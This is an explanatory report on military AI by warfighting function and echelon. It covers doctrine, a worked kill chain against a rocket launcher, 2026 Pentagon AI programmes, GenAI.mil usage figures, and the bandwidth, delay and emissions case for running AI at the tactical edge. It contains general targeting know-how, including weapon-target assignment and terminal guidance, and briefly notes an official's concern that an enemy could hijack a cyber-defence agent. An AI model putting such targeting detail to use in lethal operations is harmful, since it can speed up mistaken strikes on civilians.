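# Military AI in the warfighting functions and at the tactical edge

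## Warfighting functions, levels of command and the tactical edge

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need a trained person's eye or judgment, such as finding a vehicle in an aerial photograph, summarising a day of reports, matching trucks to loads or steering a drone. Computers have helped commanders choose between options for about half a century. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options and leave the choice to a person, back to the 1970s, when they relied on decision trees that specialists built by hand. Developers have since shifted towards training such systems on data, and armed forces are moving some of them from distant data centres onto the laptops, vehicles and drones of front-line units.

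A claim that AI works or doesn't work in war means little until someone specifies the job, the unit doing it and the kind of software. Armed forces have standard names for the jobs and the units.

### The seven functions

The US Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), the service's manual on how it intends to fight, defines a warfighting function as a group of tasks and systems "united by a common purpose". US joint doctrine, which covers all the services, has seven such groups. *The Joint Functions* (Tackett, 2024) lists them from the governing publication.

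Command and control means deciding what to do and getting the decision to everyone who has to act on it, as when a staff officer drafts tomorrow's order and sends it to subordinate units. Intelligence covers what a force knows about the enemy, terrain, weather and local civilians. An analyst going through drone footage is doing intelligence. Fires means attacking the enemy, mostly at a distance, and includes both shelling a mortar position and non-lethal attacks such as jamming. Movement and maneuver means getting troops into a better position than the enemy's, as when a platoon takes a covered route to a ridge. Routine transport, such as driving ammunition up behind that platoon, belongs to sustainment, along with fuel, food and repairs. Protection is whatever makes a force hard to find and hard to destroy, from hanging camouflage nets to defending a computer network. Information, the last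 of the seven functions, concerns how data and messages shape what people believe and decide, and includes work such as rebutting a false report about a strike.

The Army's 2022 manual lists six functions. It leaves out information, which it treats as one of five components of combat power, along with leadership, firepower, mobility and survivability. Maxwell (2025) noted in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)* that a newer edition came out in March 2025. Joint doctrine also began with six functions in 2006, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff added information as a seventh in 2017. NATO has eight because it also includes civil-military cooperation.

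The boundaries between warfighting functions are loose. The U.S. Army gives the example of an aviation unit that may serve all six of the Army's functions at the same time. Any count of AI projects by function therefore depends a good deal on who classified them.

### Echelons

An echelon is a level of command. Echelons range from the squad, a handful of soldiers under a sergeant, to the theatre headquarters, which directs every force in a region of the world. The headcounts below for squad, company and battalion come from *Military Organization*, a 1991 Los Angeles Times guide that is still roughly accurate. The planning times are order-of-magnitude estimates, except for the division's, and armies differ widely in the equipment they issue.

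| Echelon | Rough size | How far ahead it plans | Typical computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squad | 9 | Minutes to hours | Phone or tablet, radio, the chip on a small drone |
| Platoon | 20 to 40 | Hours | The same, plus drone controllers |
| Company | 150 | Hours to a day | Rugged tablets and laptops |
| Battalion | 500 to 1,000 | About a day | Laptops and vehicle-mounted computers |
| Brigade | 3,000 to 5,000 | A day or more | Small servers in vehicles or tents |
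| Division | 10,000 to 20,000 | Up to 5 days | Server racks, satellite links |
| Corps | Two to five divisions | Days to weeks | Larger server racks, links to data centres |
| Theatre | All forces in a region | Weeks or longer | Data centres and cloud services |

Formations of about brigade size and larger contain nearly every warfighting function. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a US brigade built around the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, has three infantry battalions and a reconnaissance squadron. It also has one battalion each for artillery, support and engineering, and separate companies for intelligence and signals. A squad has none of these specialists, so any AI tool it gets for intelligence or supply has to be usable by a rifleman with one free hand.

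Planning time varies as much as size does. Campbell and Fujinaka (2025), in *Balancing Integration and Synchronization in Planning*, describe how a US division splits the work between three groups of staff officers. One plans the period 120 to 72 hours ahead, another takes over from 72 to 24 hours, and the third runs the current fight. The most common breakdown, they write, is that the pace of operations pulls all three groups into the current fight, and the division then fails to ask in time for things that need days of notice, such as support from higher headquarters. In GovCIO Media's *Army’s New Intel Doctrine Prepares for a Quantum Future*, the US general Charles Costanza calls the rigid 24-hour staff routine "a bad habit" left over from twenty years of counterinsurgency. A tool that drafts plans faster has obvious appeal for a division staff, but it is less clear what a squad leader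 would do with one.

### The tactical edge, training and inference

The tactical edge consists of the forward units and devices that must work with little power and with weak or broken links to the rear. These conditions define it more than level of command does. A brigade command post that has shut off its radios to avoid enemy artillery is at the edge, even though a squad in barracks with a good internet connection is not. The U.S. Army lists both radio silence and couriers among the measures that units may need in large-scale combat. The main reasons to run AI at the edge, rather than in a data centre with much more computing power, are limited bandwidth, delay and jamming.

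A drone can carry a model that its own processor could never have trained, because running a model once takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train it. To train a model, developers feed it many examples, measure how far its output falls from the right answer, adjust its internal numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeat the process many times, usually on racks of processors in a data centre. Running the finished model on new input is called inference. For example, a model might take one frame of video and output a set of labelled boxes.

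A model's parameters normally stay fixed during inference, so repeated flights over a new camouflage pattern will not teach the model to recognize it. Somebody has to collect and label images of the pattern, retrain the model and send the new version to the unit over the same poor links.

### Four kinds of software

Wood and colleagues adopt a broad definition of AI from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which covers engineered systems that learn from data and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Their main complaint about the public debate is that people argue about "AI" in general when their evidence concerns one type of system, and criticism of one type often does not apply to another. For most military purposes, it is enough to distinguish four types.

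Detectors find and label objects in images, video or other sensor data. They can miss an object or raise a false alarm, and a tester with labelled images can count both errors. An operator who sets the detector to report less certain matches will miss fewer hidden vehicles but get more false alarms, such as tractors labelled as military vehicles.

Large language models, trained on text, answer questions, summarise and draft plans. Their errors are harder to count because the prose is fluent, so a summary that names the wrong bridge reads as well as a correct one. Checking the summary means going back to the original reports, which is the work it was supposed to save.

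Optimisers and planners search through many possible schedules, routes or pairings of weapons with targets for the one that scores best on some measure. They are often very good at this. Errors usually come from the measure, which a person chose, or from the inputs. For example, a planner may send supplies down a road that a flood cut yesterday if its data still lists the road as open.

Control software steers vehicles and drones, holds altitude, and keeps a camera or munition pointed at a target. It acts on the physical world within fractions of a second, so a mistake may cause a crash or a hit on the wrong object before anyone could read a warning.

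A detector's high score on aerial photographs is therefore no evidence about whether a language model will invent an enemy battalion. Commercial products combine these different kinds of model. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, describes its MetaConstellation platform as running vision models over satellite images and language software over text, with an interface that takes questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues remark that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny. In such a product, a detector's wrong label can later appear in a briefing as a statement of fact, several screens away from the image that would reveal the error.

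### Recommending and acting

A decision-support system only gives advice, while an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Terminal guidance falls between the two. It is on-board software that steers a drone or munition to a chosen target over the last stretch of flight. Wood and colleagues discuss it under "last mile targeting", separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement and from coordinated swarms. Whether terminal guidance makes a drone an autonomous weapon is partly a matter of definition. Much depends on whether the software can only follow the object the pilot picked or can also choose another if it loses the first.

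With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action the system takes. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. The same air-defence gun may offer both settings. How much they differ in practice depends on the time available, because a person watching the gun has little chance to stop it if the whole engagement lasts two seconds.

Decision support nominally keeps a human in the loop by design, but the value of that person's approval depends on how much they check the system's output. Wood and colleagues list several reasons to doubt its value, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and framing, in which the way a system presents options influences which one a person picks.

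### One launcher, from image to strike

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces commonly count six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is parked in a tree line some way behind the front.

A brigade's reconnaissance drone passes over the wood. This is intelligence work, and AI could do the detection, with software on the drone or at its ground station drawing a box around a shape and labeling it a launcher. That completes the "find" step. To fix the target, the brigade's intelligence section needs an exact position and preferably a second source. Signal-analysis software might match the spot to a radio transmission, and a language model might collect every report from the past two days that mentions launchers. An analyst still has to consider whether the object is a decoy.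 When the launcher starts to move, control software keeps the drone's camera on it while the brigade's operators track it.

At the targeting stage, the matter usually moves up an echelon. Under the U.S. Army's manual, divisions deal with the enemy's short- and mid-range fires and corps with mid- and long-range fires, so either could handle a mid-range launcher. If the division takes it, its command post has to decide whether to attack, with which weapon, and whether friendly troops or civilians are too close. This is command and control, and an optimiser can help by ranking the available weapons by range, flight time and remaining stock. Stock is a sustainment concern, and large-scale combat can consume a division's ammunition in 72 to 96 hours, according to the same manual. Staff officers responsible for protection check the danger to friendly forces. A commander approves the strike, which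 puts a human in the loop.

A rocket battery supporting the division engages the target. This is the fires function, and conventional ballistic calculation is enough for it without AI. If the division had sent an attack drone instead, terminal guidance might have steered it over the last few hundred metres after jamming cut the pilot's link. The battery drives off before the enemy can shoot back, which counts as movement and maneuver. The brigade's drone then returns to film the result, which is intelligence again. A detector can compare the pictures from before and after, and a language model can draft the report for division. If the enemy claims that the rockets hit a farmhouse, the division's information staff prepare the reply.

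Armies ran such chains before they used neural networks in them. The U.S. Army recounts that Ukrainian soldiers near the Russian border noticed a drone circling above them early on 11 July 2014. Soon after it left, rockets launched from Russian territory began to hit one of the brigades. The barrage lasted four minutes, cannon fire followed, and the attack virtually destroyed one battalion. Reports suggested that other equipment had first located civilian mobile phones in the assembly area and cued the drone. The account does not mention AI. AI may make such a chain faster, or allow fewer people to run it at the same speed. It can also speed up a mistake. If the shape in the wood line was a farm lorry with pipes on the back, the wrong label passes to every later step unless somebody looks at the picture again.

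### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the record is secret, and Wood and colleagues admit to some educated guesswork in their survey. The public evidence varies a lot in strength. Strategy papers and budgets are good evidence of what a government intends and will pay for, but they reveal little about whether anything works. Engineering calculations can show whether a model of a given size fits a device's memory and battery, but not whether soldiers will find it useful.

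Error rates measured in the laboratory apply in the field only to the extent that field conditions resemble the test data. To learn how a tool affects human decisions, researchers have to run experiments with people, ideally giving the tool to only some of the officers. The groups in these experiments are often small, and the participants are not under fire. Field exercises add mud, flat batteries and failing radios, but they rarely include a comparison group, and the unit or service that ran the trial often writes the report.

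War is the most realistic test but probably the worst documented. Both sides keep adapting, the people who report results often have reasons to exaggerate them, and outsiders can seldom check what a strike hit. Audits and published rules show what an armed force requires of itself and whether it met those requirements. An auditor can find that nobody tested a detector before its release without learning how accurate it is.

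## What strategies and programmes assign to AI in each function

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His order is a six-page strategy made up mostly of projects and deadlines (Department of War, 2026). Strategies like this one and the services' own announcements are the main public sources on what jobs armed forces want AI to do.

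### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth wants staff to experiment freely with leading commercial models, and tells officials to remove rules that slow them down, including those on testing and contracts. He plans to invest where he thinks the United States already leads, such as in computing power and data from two decades of combat. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to show everyone else how fast to move.

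Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An agent here is software in which a language model breaks a task into steps and carries them out, using other programs where needed. Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation so that developers and units can test ideas against a simulated enemy that also has AI.

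Under intelligence, Open Arsenal is meant to turn the study of enemy equipment into a usable weapon in hours instead of years. Hegseth writes that Project Grant will turn deterrence from static postures into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", but he doesn't describe the software. The last two projects serve the Pentagon's offices. GenAI.mil gives commercial language models to three million military and civilian staff, and Enterprise Agents develops methods for building agents for routine administration.

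None of the seven descriptions mentions supply, maintenance, mine clearing or air defence. Swarm Forge may involve some of these, and a classified annex covers further initiatives, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Most public information on sustainment and protection comes from the individual services.

Each project has one leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to demonstrate something to a first user. Every service, regional command and agency had 30 days to pick at least three more projects to follow the first seven. Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to measure how much people use each AI system and what it does for their mission, and to base funding mainly on those measures. He told the Pentagon's cost assessors to review the funding of exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. These two orders make later evidence harder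 to trust, because they give programme managers a reason to push up user numbers and exercise planners a reason to include AI.

Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding imperfectly aligned models, which don't reliably do what their users intend. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a commentary from the National Defense University, see the same competitive pressure but think it can make institutions less willing to evaluate systems thoroughly. They want doctrine to specify where AI may inform or speed up a commander's decision. Neither side offers data. The underlying question is whether a late system or a faulty one would lead to more deaths, and the answer probably differs between a parts forecast and a targeting tool.

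The terminology in these documents changed later in the year. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and in November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes continue. Under Marine Corps guidance, the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, so a Pentagon release about "SI" may concern an ordinary image detector.

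### An inventory by function

The table gives one or two examples for each function. "Planned" includes software still in development.

| Function | AI task | Input → output | Kind of software | Example | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Drafting and comparing plans | Orders, unit positions, supply states → candidate plans | Language-model agents, planners | Agent Network | Campaign headquarters down to units that strike | Planned |
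| Command and control | Sharing data and supporting decisions | Unit and sensor data → common picture, suggestions | Several kinds | Next Generation Command and Control | Division and below | In trials |
| Intelligence | Finding objects, collating reports | Images, reports → labelled objects, summaries | Detectors, language models | Maven Smart System | Mainly higher headquarters | Fielded |
| Fires | Matching weapons to targets | Target positions, available weapons → recommended pairings | Optimiser | FIRESTORM | Tactical headquarters | In trials (2020) |
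| Movement and maneuver | Directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles | One operator's commands → tasks for each vehicle | Planners, control software | Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Single operator | Planned |
| Protection | Aiming at small drones | Picture in the sight → moment to fire | Detector, tracking software | SMASH rifle sight | Squad | Fielded |
| Protection | Finding sea mines | Sonar images → marked objects | Detector | Project AMMO | Mine-hunting crews | In trials |
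| Sustainment | Predicting repairs and parts | Maintenance and stock records → forecasts | Prediction models, agent | Project ARIA's Team Yellowstone | Depot | Planned |
| Information | Defending networks | Sensor feeds → warnings | Models trained on network data | NETCOM Edge | Theatre and above | Fielded |
| Information | Defending networks | Sensor feeds → automatic countermeasures | Agents | Project Griffin | Army-wide | Planned |

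In command and control, an officer on a division staff might ask an agent for three ways to get a brigade across a river by Thursday. The language model would split the request into steps, pull unit positions and fuel levels from a database, call a route planner for the march times, and write up three courses of action, or candidate plans. The officer would still have to check that the march times came from the planner and that the language model didn't make them up. The Army is trying out its new command software, Next Generation Command and Control, with two divisions. A working staff would probably first use such agents in those trials.

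The best-known fielded system in the intelligence function is Maven Smart System, which combines imagery, reports and targeting tools for headquarters staff. Open Arsenal starts from technical intelligence. If engineers take apart a captured drone and learn which radio frequencies it uses, software could use that finding to produce new settings for a jammer. "Hours" is a believable target for that task, but not for a new missile, which still has to be made in a factory.

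The usual mathematical task in fires is weapon-target assignment. Suppose target *j* has value $v_j$ and weapon *i* has probability $p_{ij}$ of destroying it. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if weapon *i* goes to target *j* and 0 if it doesn't, with each weapon going to one target at most. An optimiser looks for the assignment that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_j v_j \prod_i (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

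The software assigns weapons to minimize the expected total value of the targets that survive an attack. Suppose a battery has two rockets, each with a 50% chance of destroying its target, and faces a launcher worth 10 points and a supply truck worth 6. Firing both at the launcher leaves an expected 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 points, while firing one at each leaves 5 + 3 = 8, so the software splits the rockets. If a staff officer raises the launcher's value to 20, the totals become 11 and 13, and the software assigns both rockets to the launcher. Staffs want software for this because even ten weapons and ten targets allow ten billion ways to assign every weapon. The US Army tested FIRESTORM, its program that recommends a weapon for each target, at a desert exercise in Arizona in 2020.

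Route-planning software for movement and maneuver lays a grid over the map and gives each square a score, such as the time to cross it plus a penalty if the enemy can see it. It works outward from the start, always extending the route with the lowest total score so far, until it reaches the destination. A commander who doubles the penalty for exposure will usually get a longer route with more cover.

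Directing several uncrewed vehicles adds the problem of dividing one order among them. The Pentagon is developing the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator so that a single operator can command a mixed fleet. It launched a challenge for the software in January 2026 and will announce results only when the programme ends. Pentagon officials say the system should reduce the operator's workload, but this has not yet been shown. These details come from *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the Pentagon's statement. A new command to use such fleets is also at an early stage. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December that officials had just set deadlines for it, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

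Protection includes some of the oldest automation and some of the smallest devices. Patriot air-defence batteries have been able to engage incoming missiles automatically for decades, largely by following rules that engineers wrote. The definition of AI that Wood and colleagues adopt requires a system to learn from data, so such software would hardly qualify. The SMASH sight, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, fits on a soldier's rifle. The soldier selects a drone in the sight and holds the trigger. The software then tracks the drone and calculates where to aim ahead of it, and the rifle fires only when the barrel lines up. US and British troops have received the sight. It needs no data link, so a squad under jamming can still use it.

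Much of the work on larger counter-drone weapons is connecting them to sensors. At Operation Jailbreak, a 2026 US Army effort to make different companies' machines exchange data, the defence company Epirus showed how its Leonidas microwave weapon could connect to a wider command network (Military Times, *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy*, 2026).

To find mines at sea, an underwater vehicle scans the seabed with sonar, a detector marks shapes that resemble mines, and the crew checks each one. Crews have reason to accept many false alarms, because a missed mine may sink a ship while a false alarm only takes time to check. The seabed varies between harbours, and a detector trained over sand may do poorly over rock. The US Navy's Project AMMO has worked mainly on this problem, by shortening the time needed to retrain a detector on new sonar images and return it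 to the fleet.

Sustainment gets little attention in public arguments about military AI, although its software is among the easiest to check. A predictive-maintenance model uses mileage, sensor readings and past repairs to estimate which vehicles will break down soon, and a month later the unit can count the hits and misses. If ten trucks in a fleet of 200 will fail in the next month, and the model flags 28 trucks including eight of those ten, mechanics make 20 unnecessary inspections to prevent eight breakdowns. That is a good tradeoff when an inspection takes half an hour and the parts are in stock, but a poor one if each inspection takes a truck off the road for two days.

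Forecasts of demand for parts, fuel and ammunition are all based on past consumption. Records from peacetime training are a weak guide to the first month of a large war, when units drive further and shoot far more. Team Yellowstone, part of the Army's Project ARIA, is starting at Anniston Army Depot with an agent that is meant to predict maintenance needs and get parts there before a vehicle fails. *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* (Song, 2026) describes the wider aim as an "AI-informed supply chain" for the Army's own industrial plants. A depot has good power and network connections, so this project faces few of the problems of the tactical edge.

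This section treats network defence as part of the information function, although it also counts as protection. The U.S. Army's *Data-driven innovations in AI/ML capabilities are forging NETCOM's future* reports that NETCOM, the Army's network command, runs machine learning on near real-time data from its networks. Models of this kind learn what normal traffic looks like and warn an analyst when, say, a supply clerk's account starts copying thousands of files at night. Project Griffin would go further, with agents that read sensor feeds and take defensive action on their own. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), one Army official worries that vulnerable agents would give an enemy something new to attack. For example, an enemy who took control of an agent with permission to disconnect suspicious computers could use it to disconnect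 a headquarters.

Influence analysis is more experimental. The software groups social-media posts that share wording, links and timing, and flags accounts that seem to act together. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on such tools. They can find signs of coordination, but determining whether a campaign changed anyone's mind is much harder and requires more evidence than the posts alone.

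### Where the documents promise AI at every echelon

Hegseth makes the broadest promise. "Deploying these capabilities across all echelons is simply not enough", he writes, because every echelon must also get rapid updates. He wants the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he promises more computing power "from datacenters to the edge". His promise for GenAI.mil covers "all classification levels", which refers to how secret the data may be rather than to echelons, so the Pentagon could fulfil it on office networks in Washington without giving any squad a model.

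The Army's Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence) comes closer to a plan for getting a model to a squad. The project grew out of a tabletop exercise that Dan Driscoll, then Army secretary, held with AI companies in September 2025. The U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) describes three teams. Team Gray is building agents for the Army's budget process, Team Yellowstone is working on the depot, and Team Black is developing a "model armory" to serve every operational level from data centre to tactical edge.

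A soldier would ask the armory for a model to meet a particular need, such as detecting a certain type of vehicle in drone footage, and would get one that runs without a connection. Somebody has to build or adapt that model beforehand and make it small enough for the soldier's device, and the soldier has to download it before the link fails. The armory would spare soldiers the technical work of choosing and installing a model, but planning ahead would still be necessary, because a unit that meets an unfamiliar vehicle during radio silence can use only the models it has already loaded.

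Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that software companies can support big models on the Army's office networks, but that the challenge is getting "that same experience or same capability down to the tactical edge". Driscoll, whom Chiulli credits with launching this "moonshot", resigned at the end of August 2026, so ARIA has also lost its original sponsor.

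The Army has also been working out which AI each echelon needs, a sensible question given how far a corps and a company differ in equipment and planning time. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* lists the question as one element of its roadmap, "from Corps to company and below", and officials hope the divisions trying out the new command software will help answer it. "All echelons" therefore describes an ambition that the Army hasn't yet turned into a list of tools.

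The same officials want soldiers and developers to be able to fine-tune models (train them a little further on new examples) at the edge. A unit could then update its detector without waiting for a data centre, though it would need enough computing power and somebody able to notice if the retrained model had become worse at anything else.

The Marine Corps began by training its personnel. Its AI implementation plan sets tasks and milestones for the whole service, following a 2024 strategy that called for a better-trained workforce and wide use of AI. In May 2026, the Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* made part of the plan an order. The message describes AI as "the first among equals" among emerging technologies and warns that an adversary may exploit such technologies more effectively. Training can reach a remote outpost more easily than a server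 can. The Corps can also count who has finished the course, but completion is weak evidence that a tired Marine will spot a wrong answer from an AI system.

### Other countries

China's public documents set a general direction but give little detail. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and the 2019 defence white paper describes "intelligent" warfare as approaching. Chinese military writers speak of "intelligentized warfare", and Annett and Giordano treat the spread of that concept as one of the pressures on US forces to move faster. Neither the plan nor the white paper assigns named systems to echelons, so they don't contain enough to fill in the table above for China, and outsiders have to rely on tenders, parades and military journals.

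The British defence ministry's 2022 AI strategy aimed to make the armed forces "AI ready", and covered skills, data and computing as well as weapons. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review was more specific, promising a "digital targeting web" in 2027 to connect sensors and weapons across the services, at a cost of more than £1 billion. In this report's terms, that money goes mainly to command and control, intelligence and fires.

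NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Much of the text concerns principles of responsible use and common standards, which makes sense for an alliance whose members own nearly all of the forces. In 2025 NATO also bought its own system, a version of Maven Smart System for its operational command, which is at the highest echelon.

Israel set up an administration for AI and autonomy in its defence ministry at the start of 2025. It has published much less than the United States about which units use which systems, and a good part of the public record on Israeli systems comes from journalists and the military's replies to them.

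Ukraine's approach starts closer to the front. Since 2023 the government has run Brave1, a programme that gives grants to defence companies and helps them test products with military users. Foreign armies have begun to copy Ukrainian practice. Driscoll told reporters that the idea for Operation Jailbreak came from a visit to allied training sites in Germany, where he saw Ukrainians using drones, sensors and weapons on a single network. The Army then brought 600 people and 50 companies to Colorado in May 2026, and 70 companies took part in a second event in Florida that ended in August. According to Military Times, the Army considers the effort proof that machines from different makers can exchange data in real time.

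### Users and money

GenAI.mil has the most published numbers of any programme, but its user counts establish little on their own. The Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and announced at the end of August 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok, according to Fortune (2026). The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reports more than one million unique users by February 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) reported an official's figure of more than 1.2 million in April.

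The later counts of GenAI.mil users are harder to reconcile. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of 1.5 million users, up from 80,000 in December. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described them as daily users. Two weeks later the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2026), said just over 1.6 million people had ever used the platform. If both figures were right, more than nine in ten people who had ever used it were using it every day. That would be extraordinary for office software, and it's more likely that someone confused two measures.

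Fortune put the total number of GenAI.mil users at 1.7 million at the start of September. Three weeks later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than that total. The arrival of ChatGPT may have attracted many new users, or the Pentagon may have changed how it counts them.

Most recorded uses are office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* mentions memos, slides and award packages, and The Next Web mentions job descriptions and reports to Congress. In June the CDAO also moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for Pentagon policy, onto GenAI.mil. Such a tool can find relevant passages and add them to the model's input, so that the answer is based on actual documents. This reduces invented answers but doesn't prevent them. Some service members told reporters they were uneasy that GenAI.mil drew by default on cached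 Google search results, and others doubted that the platform was a "military force multiplier". *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that users had built more than 100,000 custom agents by July. That is about one for every 17 users, but the figure doesn't show how widely or how often each agent is used.

These user counts show that a very large share of a workforce of three million has tried a language model at work, which was not true a year earlier. They don't show whether the memos got better, how many errors went uncaught or how much time anyone saved. They also provide almost no information about the seven warfighting functions, since a sergeant who drafts an award citation and an officer who drafts an operation order each count as one user.

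Budgets are better evidence of intention than strategies, provided that requests are kept separate from contracts. *How AI Is Transforming the Army's Future Battlefield Strategy*, published by Potomac Officers Club, a company that runs events for defence contractors, reports fiscal 2027 requests of nearly $4 billion for Next Generation Command and Control and nearly $30 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers and secure data centres. Congress may grant less. If it granted both in full, the Pentagon would spend more than seven times as much on the AI Arsenal as on the Army's main effort to get data and software to its divisions, regardless of any promises in the strategy about the edge. The comparison is rough, because the command programme also pays for office networks, and data centres can train models that later run on drones.

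In July 2026 the Pentagon awarded Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for work on its War Data Platform, ExecutiveGov reported. Much of that work is data handling, cybersecurity and a help desk. The data handling matters for AI because the quality of a supply forecast or a planning agent is limited by the quality of the records it uses.

Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that outside experts have asked the renamed AI office to publish more about its work, as its predecessor did. They might ask for figures on what the Pentagon's AI systems do for the mission. In his strategy, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to measure this as well as how much people use the systems, but nearly all the figures that officials have given for GenAI.mil are about use.

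## The engineering case for running AI at the edge

Mario Roberts, the chief AI officer for US Army Intelligence, has the same trouble as the Army's acting chief information officer in getting AI from office networks to forward units. "The things I deploy today in the cloud, I can't deploy at the edge," he told an interviewer, according to ExecutiveGov. Armies have mostly physical reasons to take on this difficulty rather than leave every model in a data centre and have units send it questions and pictures by radio. Simple arithmetic shows how much several of these reasons matter.

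### Narrow and broken links

Suppose a brigade has ten drones in the air, each sending 4 Mbit/s (million bits per second) of video to a data centre, where a detector looks for vehicles. Together, the drones need a continuous 40 Mbit/s. If each drone runs the detector itself, it can instead send one 200-byte report a second, enough for a label, a position, a time and a confidence score. At eight bits to a byte, the reports take 1,600 bits a second per drone and 16 kbit/s for all ten, which is 1/2,500 of the video traffic. The numbers in this and later worked examples are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

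If the drone sends only a label, nobody at headquarters can check whether a reported launcher is actually a farm lorry. Sending a 50-kilobyte still image with each new detection would help. Each image uses as much capacity as 250 reports, but the link can handle that if the drone sends one per object rather than one every second.

Ukrainian soldiers produce more than 600 terabytes of data a day, according to Forrest Ansell, a US signal officer who served with the group supporting Ukraine, in DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission*. That averages about 56 billion bits per second, or as much as 14,000 of the drones above would produce by streaming round the clock. Ansell concludes that the Ukrainians need AI to analyse it all, but where the AI should run also depends on the available links, because a headquarters on a fibre-optic cable can receive far more data than a vehicle with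 a radio. *Operationalizing Artificial Intelligence and the Edge Continuum for Joint All-Domain Dominance* (Cartwright and Kandasamy, 2023) notes that an aircraft can gather up to a terabyte in one flight. Sending a terabyte over a 40 Mbit/s link would take about 56 hours.

Links also fail altogether. Josiah Turner, another signal officer back from the same mission, said the Ukrainians were losing more than 3,000 handheld radios and 300 Starlink satellite terminals a month. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes Ivy Mass, a large exercise in which US Army engineers imitated an enemy that severs communications while the 4th Infantry Division trained.

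One alternative to edge AI is to add more ways of communicating. According to Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026), the Army is moving from backup plans that soldiers work through step by step to several layers of communication that reinforce one another. If a unit has four links that fail independently, and each is down 30% of the time, all four are down 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8% of the time. But links rarely fail independently, because wide-band jamming or an order for radio silence can stop several at once, so the true figure is probably higher, perhaps much higher.

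### Delay

If a data centre steers a drone flying at 30 m/s with a delay of 0.2 s, the drone moves 6 m before each correction arrives. Software can compensate for a steady delay by predicting where the drone will be. This works less well when the delay varies between 0.1 and 0.5 s, because the drone's position is then uncertain by 12 m.

This is a good reason to run control software on the drone, including the terminal guidance that Ukrainian drones use. A division's planners work up to five days ahead, so a delay of a fifth of a second is no reason to run a language model at their command post.

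### Radio emissions

An enemy can locate a unit by its radio traffic. Ansell warned that Russian forces can detect a unit's antennas, cables or generator heat and attack it within minutes. The Field Artillery Association's *If You Transmit, You Are Targetable* explains that the longer a unit transmits, the more likely an enemy is to locate it. The U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* ranks radio direction finding as the most acute electronic threat to its armoured battalions and singles out command posts, which often stay in place and transmit steadily. DefenseScoop reports that an Army doctrine note called it "suicidal" to use older-style command posts against a modern adversary.

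On a 1 Mbit/s radio, the reports from all ten drones would take about one second of airtime per minute. The safety gain depends on what else is transmitting. A remotely controlled drone may keep its radio on anyway, so running the detector on board does less to hide it than it would for a drone that flies itself.

A command post that replaces its satellite link with a rack of processors may be swapping a radio signature for a thermal one, because servers give off heat and may need a generator, which does too. The Ukrainians had local suppliers make thermal covers for their Starlink terminals after heat from the terminals exposed their positions.

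### Secrecy and strikes on data centres

Security rules forbid sending some data over external networks. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) gives the example of analysts who compare features in an image with technical manuals that can run to hundreds of pages. The most capable models run in the cloud, but the analysts are not allowed to send classified images or doctrine there. That justifies putting a computer inside the secure network, but the computer could be in a guarded building a thousand kilometres from the front. Secrecy requires AI at the edge only when a forward unit has no secure link to such a building.

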